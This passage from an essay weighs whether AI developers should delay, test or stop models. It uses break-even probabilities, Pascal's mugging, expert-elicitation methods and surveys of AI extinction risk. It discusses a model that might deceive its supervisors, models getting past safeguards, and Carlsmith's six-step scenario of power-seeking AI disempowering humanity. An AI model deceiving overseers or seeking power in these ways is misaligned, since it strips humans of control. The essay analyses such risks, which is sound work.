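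*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that cites Mengesha, reports that its writer had not yet seen any computer modelling of this kind for AI. The closest work may be a series of exercises at RAND. Girven reports that his team has run 52 two-hour sessions with policymakers, researchers and people from industry. Each session uses one of nine crisis scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking). The sessions are meant to prepare people for a crisis, not to predict one. They can expose a bad plan, but 52 sessions cover far fewer combinations of assumptions than a computer could.

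Developers and governments can use part of the method without a large model by deciding in advance what would make them revise a plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tying such decisions to observable events. Its examples include AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either event would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress. A developer that had chosen to delay could add more direct signs of danger from its own systems, such as a model getting past safeguards that had stopped earlier models.

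## Break-even probabilities and the value of delay

A developer can sometimes choose between two options without estimating how likely a disaster is. It only needs to calculate the break-even probability, at which the two options are equally good, and judge whether the real probability is above or below it. For example, if the break-even probability is 2%, a developer that doesn't know whether a disaster is 5% or 30% likely may still be confident that the real probability is above it.

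### Finding where the choice flips

In the payoff table for the model that might deceive its supervisors, delaying to add safeguards costs 15 units compared with proceeding if the failure mode is not real (85 instead of 100). It saves 900 if the failure mode is real (−100 instead of −1000). If *p* is the probability that it is real, the two options are equally good when

15(1 − *p*) = 900*p*

so *p* is 15/915, or about 1.6%. Proceeding is better below that figure and delaying is better above it. Compared with stopping, delaying gains 85 if the failure mode is not real and loses 50 if it is, which gives a break-even probability of 85/135, or about 63%. Delaying is therefore the best of the three options anywhere between 1.6% and 63%.

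Someone who believes Christiano's 10% and someone who thinks the figure is 40% can agree to delay without settling their disagreement. A sceptic who wants to proceed has to argue that the probability is below 1.6%, which is a much stronger claim than calling the danger unlikely. Anyone who wants to stop has to argue that the failure is more likely than not.

Christiano made a similar argument in Toronto. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him telling the audience that the danger was "credible and plausible enough" to prepare for, whether they put its probability at 5%, 50% or 90%. Henry adds that the odds should affect how much we spend on understanding AI systems, but not whether we try to. With the values in the table, delaying is the best choice at 5% and 50%, and stopping is best at 90%. So the exact probability matters little for modest precautions but a good deal for drastic ones.

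The break-even probabilities also depend on the values assigned to the outcomes, which somebody has to choose. If proceeding could lose 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the first break-even probability falls from 1.6% to about 0.15%. If the losses from delaying and stopping also grow tenfold, it is about 0.17%, and the probability above which stopping beats delaying falls from 63% to about 15%. But if all the benefits are ten times larger too, the figures return to 1.6% and 63%. A critic who argues for caution by assuming a bigger possible disaster therefore needs a reason why the possible benefits would not grow with it.

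### Pascal's mugging

Every further tenfold increase in the loss makes the break-even probability about ten times smaller. If proceeding could cause a loss of 15 quadrillion units, a delay that loses 15 is worthwhile once the probability of that loss exceeds about one in a quadrillion. People can sensibly argue about whether a danger is more than 1.6% likely, but nobody can tell whether a story about the end of the world has a probability above or below one in a quadrillion. No rebuttal is reliable enough to push the probability that low, so almost any such story would justify a delay.

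Philosophers know this difficulty as Pascal's mugging. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's original version, recounted in the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back many times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of getting ten times his money back at perhaps one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times, but Pascal replies that the mugger is much less likely to keep such a large promise, since he probably doesn't have the money.

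The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he has them and will keep his word. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. The promise has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands over the wallet.

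Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with a threat of human extinction. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a plague, and that the brewery that made his beer will finish a vaccine in time only if he buys one more pint. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the rest of the story one in a million, so the combined chance is one in a quadrillion. But ten quadrillion people could live in the future, so the pint saves an expected ten lives. He objects that humanity will almost certainly die out from some other cause first. Even if he puts the chance of that at 99%, the pint still saves an expected tenth of a life.

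You can tell such stories about every option, but they may not cancel out. Balfour's mugger warns Pascal that driving to one shop could kill a diplomat who is on the way to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal counters that the other shop's bright orange branding might make some future leader more irritable and rash. The mugger agrees that there are stories on both sides but denies that they are *exactly* equally likely, and with stakes this large even the smallest difference would settle the choice. Hansson's tests would let Pascal dismiss both stories, but a strict maximiser of expected value has to keep looking for the difference.

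The same problem arises with AI, because assigning extinction a lower value in the table gives more weight to the dangers of delaying as well as to those of proceeding.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, however much is at stake. People who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor or close to death, because they keep giving up what they have for chances that almost never succeed. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* illustrates the appeal of this proposal with a choice between a certain 990 and a 0.1% chance of a million, with a loss of 10 otherwise. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value. It makes sense if you can take it millions of times, but you will almost certainly lose if you can take it only once.

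Ignoring probabilities below some cut-off would protect Pascal, but the level is arbitrary, and the rule can stop people from taking actions that are plainly worthwhile when many people take them. Rethink Priorities describes an example from Richard Chappell in which an asteroid is about to destroy all life. A billion people could each pay a moderate amount for a missile with a one in a billion chance of knocking the asteroid off course. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody fires and everyone dies. If they all fire, there is about a 63% chance that at least one missile succeeds. Someone using this cut-off would also have no reason to prefer a free missile with a one in a billion chance to one with half that chance.

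The result can also depend on how finely you divide the outcomes. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a whole number of dollars chosen at random between −1 and some very large number. You can lose at most a dollar and will probably win a lot, but the probability of each particular prize falls below the cut-off for being considered. A developer could similarly dismiss an AI catastrophe by dividing it into thousands of specific routes and finding each one too unlikely to consider. To prevent this, the cut-off has to apply to the total probability of outcomes at least as bad as a given one.

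Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem also arises without cut-offs. In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower again, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is for an unimaginably long life but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

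Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value risky options must be reckless, be timid, or give up transitivity. A reckless theory trades any certain good for a minuscule chance of something vast. A timid theory sometimes refuses a tiny increase in risk however large the gain. Probability cut-offs are timid, and so are limits on how good or bad an outcome can be, though some limits are easier to defend than others. For example, someone who counts only the people alive today cannot treat extinction as worse than about eight billion deaths.

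Rethink Priorities offers a narrower defence of ignoring small probabilities, on which we may round a probability down to zero when we can't distinguish it from zero on our evidence. In the asteroid example, we know how the missiles work and what chance each one has, so we have no good reason to ignore that chance. Pascal has no such model of the mugger, only a vague sense that the story is almost certainly false. His evidence is too coarse for him to distinguish a probability of one in a quadrillion from one a thousand times smaller.

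This is a good answer to the mugger, but it doesn't let developers dismiss the danger of AI. The evidence about an AI takeover is also too coarse to tell 2% from 20%, but neither is close to zero. Any cut-off high enough to exclude them would also exclude many ordinary precautions. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, points out that it is hard to find a rule that undermines mainstream efforts to protect the long-term future but not the case for wearing a seat belt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. Pascal's mugging is therefore a fair objection to someone who says developers should stop even if the danger is one in a quadrillion, but not to Christiano.

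### What a delay can teach

The break-even figure of 1.6% assumes that the developer uses a delay to add safeguards that work. A delay can also be valuable because it leaves time to learn before an irreversible step. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it for now. The owner can develop the land later, but cannot then restore it. If the owner will later learn more about the land's value in its natural state, a now-or-never analysis will favour development too much. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open "option value".

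For AI, this is a better argument for delaying the release of a model's weights than for delaying a hosted service, which the developer can withdraw. The argument also depends on learning something during the delay that could change the decision.

Suppose a delay adds no safeguards and only gives the developer time to run a test. As before, it costs 15 units of benefit if the failure mode is not real. If the failure mode is real, the test detects it with probability *d*, and the developer then stops and loses 50 instead of 1000. Otherwise the developer goes ahead and the disaster happens. The delay saves an average of 950*d* when the danger is real, so it beats proceeding when *p* is greater than

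15 / (15 + 950*d*)

The break-even probability is about 3.1% if the test detects half of real failures and about 1.7% if it detects 90%. If it detects none (*d* = 0), the formula gives 100%, so the delay is never worthwhile.

Testing can also be too weak a response. If the test detects half of real failures and the only other options are to proceed or stop, the developer should stop without waiting for the result once *p* is above about 15%. With a test that detects 90% of failures, that threshold rises to about 47%, so a better test is worth running over a much wider range of probabilities.

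False alarms make a test less valuable because the developer would sometimes stop a safe model and lose all 100 units of benefit. If 10% of safe models failed the test, the break-even probability would rise from 3.1% to about 4.7% for the weaker test, and from 1.7% to about 2.7% for the stronger one.

Developers should also be careful about proceeding just because a test finds nothing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous failure before testing, and the test detects half of such failures. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the failure and 50 of those would pass, along with the 900 safe models. A model that passes would still have about a 5% chance of having the failure, well above the 1.6% at which adding safeguards is better than proceeding. If the test detected 90% of failures, that chance would fall to about 1.1%, and the developer could reasonably go ahead.

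Some current tests may be closer to the weaker kind. Henry quotes Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside models (interpretability) at Google DeepMind. Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model has goals its developers did not intend, "but failure to do so tells us little". Test results are also useful only if the people deciding understand them. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that people increasingly make decisions about frontier AI under time pressure, so a written safety argument may no longer show that the decision-makers understand the system. A delay could give them time to understand it.

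### Acting before the disputes are settled

Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before that, thinks there is no time to wait for better evidence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. This is a rough figure that reflects several unresolved, fundamental disputes about AI safety. He expects them to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now.

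The imprecision of Irving's 50% estimate only slightly weakens the case for a delay. If the break-even probability is roughly 1.6%, his estimate could be 30 times too high and delaying would still be about as good as proceeding. The imprecision matters more for a permanent stop, because 50% is below the table's break-even figure of 63% but above the 15% that applies if the losses are ten times larger. His estimate also covers the development of smarter-than-human AI as a whole, so a company deciding about one model can't simply use 50% in the table.

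Irving's proposal could make sense despite his pessimism about the disputes. If nobody is going to learn anything in time, *d* is close to zero and a delay that only allows time for a test is pointless. But a pause could also postpone the point at which it becomes too late, giving researchers more time. It could also be worthwhile for reasons other than learning, such as adding safeguards. The case for a pause therefore needs either an account of which questions research could answer or evidence that the safeguards would work, depending on the pause's purpose.

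Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, writes that many people around her worry about regulating AI too much or in the wrong way. She thinks the stakes of overregulation are minuscule compared with those of underregulation, and that badly designed rules will mostly just slow AI down. She compares people who fear a very long halt to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She thinks such a long halt is unlikely because people would not forget about something so valuable.

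The table supports Grace's first point as long as the delay is temporary, since delaying gives up 15 and saves 900. Her second point matters more than it may seem, because if half of all such delays became permanent, the break-even probability between proceeding and delaying would rise from 1.6% to about 6%. If the benefits of success were also ten times larger while the losses stayed the same, it would be about 38%. So people who expect enormous benefits from AI have good reason to ask whether a halt would be temporary.

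### The costs of caution

*The costs of caution*, a post by Cotra and Piper on their blog Planned Obsolescence, gives a sympathetic account of what would be lost by delaying AI, although both still want a delay. About 150,000 people die every day, and they argue that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers. AI could provide the equivalent of hundreds of millions, all better than the best humans, and might cure within years diseases that we would otherwise cure in 2200. Cotra and Piper object to critics who ask why anyone would risk the world for "trivial toys", because the hopes and the fears both assume that AI could become far more capable than people.

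One of the two had grandparents in their nineties and thought that faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. The post still argues for going slower, because the risk of a catastrophe with no recovery seems too high.

The daily death toll also gives a rough break-even figure. If a six-month pause by the whole field postponed all these cures by six months, about 27 million people would die who might have lived. Extinction would kill about eight billion, so the pause breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about a third of a percentage point. If every developer adopted a six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026, the figure would be under a tenth of a point. For a 15-year pause, it would be about ten points.

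These figures probably overstate how many lives a delay would lose, because they assume that advanced AI would prevent every death at once. One reader of the post noted that scientists designed the Covid vaccines very quickly, and that trials and manufacturing took most of the time. However, the calculation leaves out poverty and other suffering that AI might relieve.

The relevant figure is how much the pause lowers the risk, which may be far less than the risk itself. If a six-month pause removed a tenth of the risk, the risk would have to be above about 3.4% for the pause to be worthwhile. At Irving's estimate of 50%, the same pause would be worthwhile even if it removed only 1% of the risk. A 15-year pause is much harder to justify this way, since it would have to remove at least a fifth of the risk even on Irving's estimate.

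Counting future generations would make extinction far worse and the break-even figures far smaller. In his earlier essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued on these grounds that preventing extinction is much more valuable than speeding up technology, even if the extra speed would save billions of lives. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes that extinction deserves this overriding weight. The case for a short pause doesn't depend on who is right, because the figures above count only people alive now.

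Other objections concern freedom, which a count of deaths leaves out. Manton Reece (2026) quotes the technology newsletter Stratechery, whose author would rather "roll the dice" than accept a global regulatory regime on intelligence, on the grounds that living freely matters as well as surviving. A developer that pauses voluntarily avoids most of this loss of freedom, but a government that enforced a worldwide halt would not. Freedom can also be a reason to delay. Another reader of Cotra and Piper's post compared AI to a flight with a 10% chance of crashing on the way to a utopia. Some people might choose to board, but with AI everyone has to.

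A developer that pauses alone may also let others take the lead. According to *What if we just didn't build AGI*, people may privately agree that racing ahead without good safety guarantees is madness, but nobody wants to urge caution while rivals push ahead. If the failure mode is real and there is a 50% chance that a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, delaying saves only half as much, and the break-even probability rises from 1.6% to about 3.2%. If the chance is 90%, the break-even probability is about 14%. If the rival is certain to cause the disaster, the delay saves nothing and is never worthwhile.

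## Asking experts for probabilities

A break-even probability is only useful if someone can judge whether the real probability is above or below it. When there are no past cases to go by, developers and governments often ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability judgments. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) traces the first attempt to standardise it to a 1975 study of reactor safety by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The experts in that study disagreed so widely that it was unclear how to check or combine their answers, and researchers have worked on both problems since.

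### From choosing experts to pooling their answers

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe a fairly cheap version of the procedure in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

The organisers first choose 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. Seniority, publications and recommendations from colleagues are poor predictors of who will estimate well, so the main requirement is that each person understands the questions.

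The questions have to mean the same thing to every expert. "Will AI cause a disaster?" is too vague. "Will a cyberattack by an AI system shut down a national power grid for at least a day before 2031?" is much better, though the organisers would still have to define "by an AI system".

Each expert then answers alone. For a probability, they give the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then a best guess. The best guess comes last because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it. For a quantity, they also say how confident they are that the true value is inside their range, and the organisers rescale every range to the same level of confidence. For example, if an expert's best guess is 20 and they are 60% confident in a range of 10 to 40, the 90% range extends one and a half times as far on each side of the best guess, from 5 to 50.

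The experts next see each other's answers under codenames and discuss them. They don't have to agree. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence that some of them lacked and questions they interpreted differently. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average these estimates, giving each expert equal weight.

In one exercise, a group of experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their first average was 10.16 because of one outlier; everyone else's estimate was 0.5 or lower. After a discussion, three people changed their answers, including the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and that discussion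 improved both.

### Cooke's method

Discussion corrected the starfish estimate, but one bad answer can still distort an average that weights all experts equally. Roger Cooke's method, which he and two colleagues first proposed in 1988, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers or soon will. For example, experts on AI safeguards might estimate what percentage of attacks got past various filters in tests with unpublished results.

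For each question, an expert gives three values. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values over many questions.

The calibration score, also called statistical accuracy, measures how well the results fit that pattern. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the calculation. If there are *M* questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in an interval and *p* is the share that should have, we add up *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals and multiply by 2*M*. The score is the probability of getting a result at least this large by bad luck if the expert's percentages were right. (The standard calculation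 uses a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only approximate for a small number of questions.)

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so experts also get an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's answers divide the range of possible values into intervals, and the score is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over them, where *p* is the probability the expert gives an interval and *r* is the interval's share of the range. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores about 0.55.

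Multiplying the two scores gives each expert's weight, after the organisers rescale the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose three experts answer ten test questions:

| Expert | Typical answer | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50.0% |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 49.6% |
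| C | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0.3% |

C is the most specific but badly overconfident. Six of the ten true values fell outside C's ranges, when only about one should have. B is less well calibrated than A, but the difference matters little with only ten questions, and B makes up for it by being more specific. The organisers usually also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts who fall below it.

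Now suppose the experts' answers to the question that matters imply 5%, 10% and 60% chances that a new filter will fail badly. Equal weights give a combined chance of 25%, and Cooke's weights give about 8%.

Real panels can be just as lopsided. Colson and Cooke describe one in which nine experts estimated the damage from invasive species that ships had brought into the Great Lakes. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion, and the expert with the highest information score had the worst calibration. The weighted combination gave all the weight to two experts and had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.044 for the equally weighted combination. The two combinations produced similar middle estimates.

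There is decent evidence that weighting helps. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 studies with 516 experts, only 133 of whom had calibration scores above the usual statistical cut-off of 0.05. It used about 80% of each study's test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Weighting beat equal averaging in 42 of the 49 studies on a score that combines calibration and specificity. The advantage came from more specific answers, since the average calibration score was slightly worse with weighting (0.43) than with equal averaging (0.54). One of the method's inventors ran this comparison, and it covers only the test questions. Researchers later learned the answers to the questions they actually cared about in only two of 45 earlier studies.

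The method is hard to apply to an AI catastrophe. Colson and Cooke think expert judgment works best for questions like how toxic a new substance is to humans, which researchers could measure in principle and for which they have related measurements in animals. They say it is unsuitable when there is no relevant expertise or measurement, as with the behaviour of a god, and that nobody may be able to predict outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour. AI takeover is somewhere in between. Organisers could write good test questions about filters or benchmarks, but Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect people who are good at one kind of estimate to be good at another. The main surveys on AI catastrophe report medians instead, so every participant counts equally.

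### What the surveys found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI and other risks, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They spent months trying to persuade each other, with money for those who succeeded. The median AI expert still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, Hadshar's summary of the results gives 12% for the AI experts and about 2% for the superforecasters.

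The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent put the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5%. Only about 15% of those invited took part.

Both surveys predate most of today's AI. The most recent results come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a round from May and June 2026, in which participants estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, under two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at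 mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

The estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) look much more alarming. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. The experts estimated that if developers and governments carried on as usual, 18 of 24 types of AI risk would each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

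| Survey | Group | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Delphi study, 2025 | AI experts | Over a million deaths or $100 billion lost by 2030, for each of 24 risks | Over 10% for 18 of them |
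| Expert panel, 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% |

### How much the answers move

Much of the difference between the two latest surveys probably comes from what they count as a catastrophe. One set the threshold at 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the Delphi study required a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. For comparison, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a post announcing the Delphi results, adds that "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" also counted. Someone who hears that experts think an AI catastrophe is more than 10% likely could easily imagine something far worse than the experts had in mind.

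Wording can affect estimates even when the outcome stays the same. AI Impacts asked a different group of the researchers it surveyed how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. The median was 10%, twice the figure for AI causing it in any way. The two figures are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause it. In a survey of the public that accompanied the persuasion tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% under one phrasing and one in 15 million under another.

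Organisers can also misread the answers. In an early round, members of the expert panel predicted what percentage of their colleagues would later say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The organisers reported these percentages as the probability of each kind of progress. But someone who is 70% sure that progress will be slow might answer 95%, because they expect nearly everyone to agree once it has happened. After readers pointed this out, the institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel.

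The persuasion tournament could also have produced a different median with different participants. Among the experts, 42% had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong, as people may join because they find the arguments convincing.

More discussion may not settle such disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The project found explanations for only about one percentage point of the gap. The groups gave fairly similar answers, 40% and 30%, for a wider range of severe harms over the next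 thousand years, so they disagreed more about how soon and in what way AI could go badly wrong than about whether it could.

### The case for ignoring the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that better surveys would not make these estimates reliable enough. A government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a probability estimated without a sound method can't provide one. They consider three ways to support a probability.

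The most common way to estimate a risk is to look at similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by looking at extinct animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't learn from any of these cases whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

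A good theory can make up for a lack of cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how often large ones should happen. Physics also gives a rough idea of how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. There is no comparable theory of how AI companies, governments and future AI systems will behave.

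That leaves personal judgment, but a forecaster's good record is little evidence that their estimates for rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor show this by imagining two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they predict, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% confident of telling which was better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates the probability of unlikely disasters can therefore have an excellent record.

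The estimates may be too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and those who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules give a forecaster an infinitely bad score for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so anyone unsure of the right figure has a reason to err upwards. These biases are plausible, but nobody has measured how large they are.

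### Progress is easier to score than catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about forecasts of AI progress, because these can soon be checked. Both groups in the persuasion tournament underestimated this progress. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI models reached that level in July 2025.

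Forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where models scored 82% against a forecast of 62%.

The expert panel has also had trouble keeping up with AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey round that opened in April 2026. The median expert expected that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

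Superforecasters who underestimated AI progress might still be right to give low odds of catastrophe, because predicting how capable AI will become is different from predicting what it will do and how people will respond. For example, they might be right that companies will keep control of their systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Their records therefore give little basis for choosing between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

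Faster progress is still relevant to the risk if we think more capable AI is more dangerous. Suppose someone accepts the panel's estimates of a 2% risk by 2100 with slow progress and a 10% risk with rapid progress, and ignores the cases in between. If they raise the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 80%, their overall estimate should rise from 3.6% to 8.4%. The record on progress supports that change, but we can't use it to check whether the 2% and 10% estimates were reasonable.

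### Deciding with unreliable numbers

Forecasters can reply that a decision made without a number still rests on a judgment about the risk. A government that leaves AI unrestricted is acting as if the danger were small enough to accept, and an explicit figure would at least let other people challenge that judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that nothing is wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events, but they object that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. Forecasters could avoid much of this problem by giving a range and their reasons for it.

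Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusion also depends on judgments of this kind, because they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of the essay replied that if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, and the reader suggested that policies should also be useful if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a note that the burden of evidence is on those who want to limit freedom. They may be right, but the unreliability of the forecasts doesn't establish who should have to prove their case.

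Another reader raised a problem that affects developers more directly. We can't tell from a single probability of doom how much a policy would change the risk. With asteroids, we can estimate the risk if nobody intervenes. With AI there is no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. The Delphi study partly addresses this with a second scenario, in which people take practical measures to reduce the risks. In that scenario, the number of risks to which experts gave a more than 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. The experts therefore seem to think precautions would help, but the result doesn't show which precautions account for the drop.

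Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these forecasts in public policy but accept that companies may find them helpful. A company can delay its own model without justifying the decision to every citizen. But if it goes ahead, it exposes other people to the risk, and they could reasonably ask for a better justification than a low probability estimate from a survey.

The disagreement matters more for some decisions than for others. By the earlier count of lives, a six-month pause by the whole field breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about a third of a percentage point. On the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, the pause would have to remove nearly 90% of the total risk, which is hard to believe. On the AI experts' 3%, it would have to remove about 11%, and on Irving's 50%, less than 1%. We can't yet tell from surveys which figure is right. A cheap safeguard could be worthwhile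 on all three if it works, and experts' judgments about whether it works can be tested.

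## Building an estimate from a failure scenario

One way to estimate the probability of a failure scenario is to write it as a series of steps and estimate the probability of each one, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole scenario. Surveys about AI catastrophe usually ask for a single probability, so readers can't tell which step an expert doubts. With separate estimates, people who disagree about the total can find the step they disagree about and look for evidence about it.

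### Carlsmith's six steps

Two years before he wrote about scheming, Carlsmith built an estimate from a failure scenario in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021). In the scenario, AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and hacking, and make plans with a good understanding of how power would help them succeed. He estimated the chance that people permanently lose control to such systems by 2070.

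| Step, assuming the earlier ones happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
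| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without saying which steps had changed.

He found the third step especially hard to judge. A system could behave well in training and still have a bad goal, but training against visible power-seeking might remove most of the danger, and ordinary tests might catch many of the remaining problems. On the fifth step, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far from disempowering humanity.

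Reasonable people could easily choose other figures for these two steps. If we keep Carlsmith's figures for the other four, the total varies as follows:

| | Fifth step 10% | Fifth step 40% | Fifth step 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third step 10% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Third step 40% | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| Third step 80% | 2.6% | 10.3% | 20.6% |

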